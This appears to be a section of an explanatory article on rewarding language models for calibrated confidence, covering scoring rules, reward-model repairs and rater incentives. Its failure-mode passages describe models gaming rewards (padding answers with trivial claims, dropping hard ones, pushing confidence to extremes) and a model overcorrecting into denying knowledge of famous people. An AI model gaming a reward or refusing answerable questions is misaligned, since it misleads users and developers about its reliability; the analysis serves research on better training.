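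The score penalizes ranges that are too narrow for the confidence claimed. In the planning example, the council decided 60% of applications in 7 to 9 weeks, 30% in 10 to 16, and 10% in 17 to 30. If decisions are spread evenly within each group, "7 to 9 weeks" has an average score of 55 as a 90% range, "7 to 16 weeks" scores 24, and "7 to 23 weeks" scores 20 (lower is better). "7 to 16 weeks" contains 90% of decisions, but the slowest 10% fall beyond it, some by as much as 14 weeks. An assistant trained on this score would therefore warn homeowners about long delays more than one trained only to reach 90% coverage.

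### Repairing the reward model

All these rewards can be calculated only when the correct answer is known. Assistants also learn from reward models, which favor confident wording and can favor vague answers. Researchers have tried to remove these biases in several ways.

Leng and colleagues tested two changes to preference training with PPO, a standard training algorithm. One of them, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on pairs of identical answers with different confidence scores attached. The model is trained to give the higher reward to the high-confidence version if human raters had preferred the answer, and to the low-confidence version if they had rejected it. Before this training, one reward model gave the higher reward to the high-confidence version of 94% of the rejected answers. Afterwards it did so for 38%, and it was about as good as before at telling preferred answers from rejected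 ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Stating high confidence raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. Suppose the average score is 1. An answer that scores 3 receives a reward of 4.6 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.4 if it stated 10%. An answer that scores −1 receives −2.6 at 90% and 0.6 at 10%.

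On school mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning, a version of Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 0.26 after ordinary PPO, 0.19 after PPO-M and 0.15 after PPO-C. Accuracy rose slightly, and scores on tests of general conversation barely changed. However, the confidence scores were hardly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 52% of the time after ordinary PPO and 55–56% after PPO-M or PPO-C, where chance would be 50%. Most of the improvement in calibration seems to have come from stating lower confidence overall. A version for direct preference optimization did better on another model, where right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones 72% of the time, up from 53%.

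PPO-C's formula also isn't a proper scoring rule. The adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, so the best choice is always 100% for an above-average answer and 0% for any other. A model trained on it for long enough might stop using intermediate confidence levels. Both methods also depend on raters' preferences or the reward model's scores, so a convincing invented date could still earn a bonus for confidence.

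Fein and colleagues changed the reward models' internal activity instead. They recorded it for many answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", then subtracted one average from the other to get a pattern of activity that marks hedging. They removed that pattern from the activity for new answers before the reward model scored them. Afterwards, the models generally favored an unhedged answer when they could identify the right answer, and a hedged one when they couldn't. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

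The right amount to remove varies by model. In a test with "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels, Fein and colleagues measured how well each model's preferred label matched its accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match. Fully removing the patterns for those labels raised the match from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, although removing half as much did the second model no harm. Removing one and a half times the pattern left almost no relationship in either model, so the patterns evidently contain some real information about confidence as well as the bias. The researchers tested only the reward models, so it is unclear how much an assistant trained with them would improve.

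Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual training pairs to reduce reward models' bias toward vagueness. They took pairs of answers in which neither was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vaguer, and trained the models to prefer the other answer. The models' rate of disagreement with human judges about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, with almost no change in general quality. But similar training against flattery and list formatting slightly increased disagreement, because the models had not been especially biased toward either and now penalized them too much.

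Training pairs that favor specific answers over vague ones could encourage false precision, because they don't teach a reward model that unsupported details are bad. A reward model trained only on such pairs might learn to prefer "1823" to "the 1820s" regardless of the evidence. Developers would need some pairs where the year wins because the records support it, and others where the decade wins because the records support nothing more specific.

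### Scoring raters after the truth is known

Developers could also wait until the truth was known and pay raters according to how accurate their chosen answers turned out to be. Raters would then have a reason to consider whether extra detail was likely to be true.

Paying raters only for choosing true answers would teach the reward model to favor vagueness. "The 1820s" is at least as likely to be true as "1823", so a rater would always choose the coarser answer. The payment would also need credits for specificity like those above, so that a rater with the same evidence as the model would expect to lose points by choosing the year and gain points by choosing the decade. Alternatively, the developer could ask raters how likely each answer is to be true and pay them according to the Brier score of their estimates.

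The rater who chose the specific year will still seem to have judged well three times in ten, so payments must depend on results across many questions for careful raters to earn more.

Waiting also limits which questions developers can use. A forecast of next week's rainfall is easy to check, but a planning decision takes months, and the date a mill was built may never be certain. If developers used only questions that resolved quickly, the reward model would learn little about the others. A practical alternative is to include questions whose answers the developer already knows but raters can't easily look up. The developer could then score raters' choices on those questions the same day and give more weight to raters who did well.

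Once the outcome of a predicted event is known, developers can reward a model according to that outcome instead of relying on raters. Turtel and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, train models to predict the future this way. Raters are more useful for judging whether an answer is clear or relevant, because no later event will settle that.

### How these rewards can fail

A reward that heavily penalizes errors can make a model hedge or abstain too much. In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the blogger kalomaze tried to stop Qwen3-8B from inventing facts about researchers who didn't exist. kalomaze trained a reward model on questions about real and fictitious people, so that it favored admitting ignorance about the fictitious people and answering properly about the real ones. In early runs, the two kinds of question were unbalanced and the reward had no upper limit, and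 Qwen3-8B began to deny knowing famous people. kalomaze fixed this by balancing the questions and training the model to match the range of scores that good answers received, instead of seeking ever higher scores. The result comes from one small model, but combining balanced examples with a limited reward is sensible for any of these methods.

The Brier score protects against underconfidence because it penalizes understating confidence as much as overstating it. Rewards for abstaining offer less protection. Damani and colleagues trained a model that earned half a point for saying it didn't know, and its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, hardly better than the 0.37 from ordinary training. They point out that such a reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below 50%. It may also stop the model from attempting hard questions it could have learned to answer.

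Easy claims are a problem whenever a model can select which claims to include. Suppose a developer applies RLCR to every claim in a history of the village and adds up the rewards. "The mill had walls" would earn nearly a full point, so the model could raise its total by padding its answer with such claims. If the developer averaged the rewards instead, the model could raise its average by leaving out anything difficult. Extra reward for finer-grained claims avoids this only if obvious claims earn nothing, so the developer has to compare each claim with what a reader would have guessed anyway.

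Easy questions can also hide poor calibration. Damani and colleagues' ordinary model stated 85–100% confidence on every collection of questions. It looked well calibrated on a common-sense collection because it happened to get about 90% of those questions right. Developers therefore need test questions that the model often gets wrong.

The user also has to see the model's confidence. RLCR models report it in a separate field after the answer, so if an app displays only the answer, the user might see "1823" without the model's 30% confidence rating.

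False precision is hardest to penalize when a question has no checkable answer. If a user asks why a mill closed and no record gives a reason, the Brier score, the threshold penalty and the interval score have no true value to use, and waiting won't produce one. Repaired reward models can still score the answer, but Fein and colleagues tested theirs mostly on questions with known answers. RLCR's better calibration on unfamiliar collections of questions suggests that some caution carries over, though those questions also had known answers.

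Developers can penalize false precision without knowing the true answer, as long as they know the evidence for it is missing. Damani and colleagues removed the paragraphs that contained the answer, and kalomaze invented the people. A developer could likewise give a model a village's records with every mention of the mill's closure removed, ask why the mill closed, and penalize any answer that states a cause as fact. The developer would also need to include villages whose records do give the reason, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse every such question.
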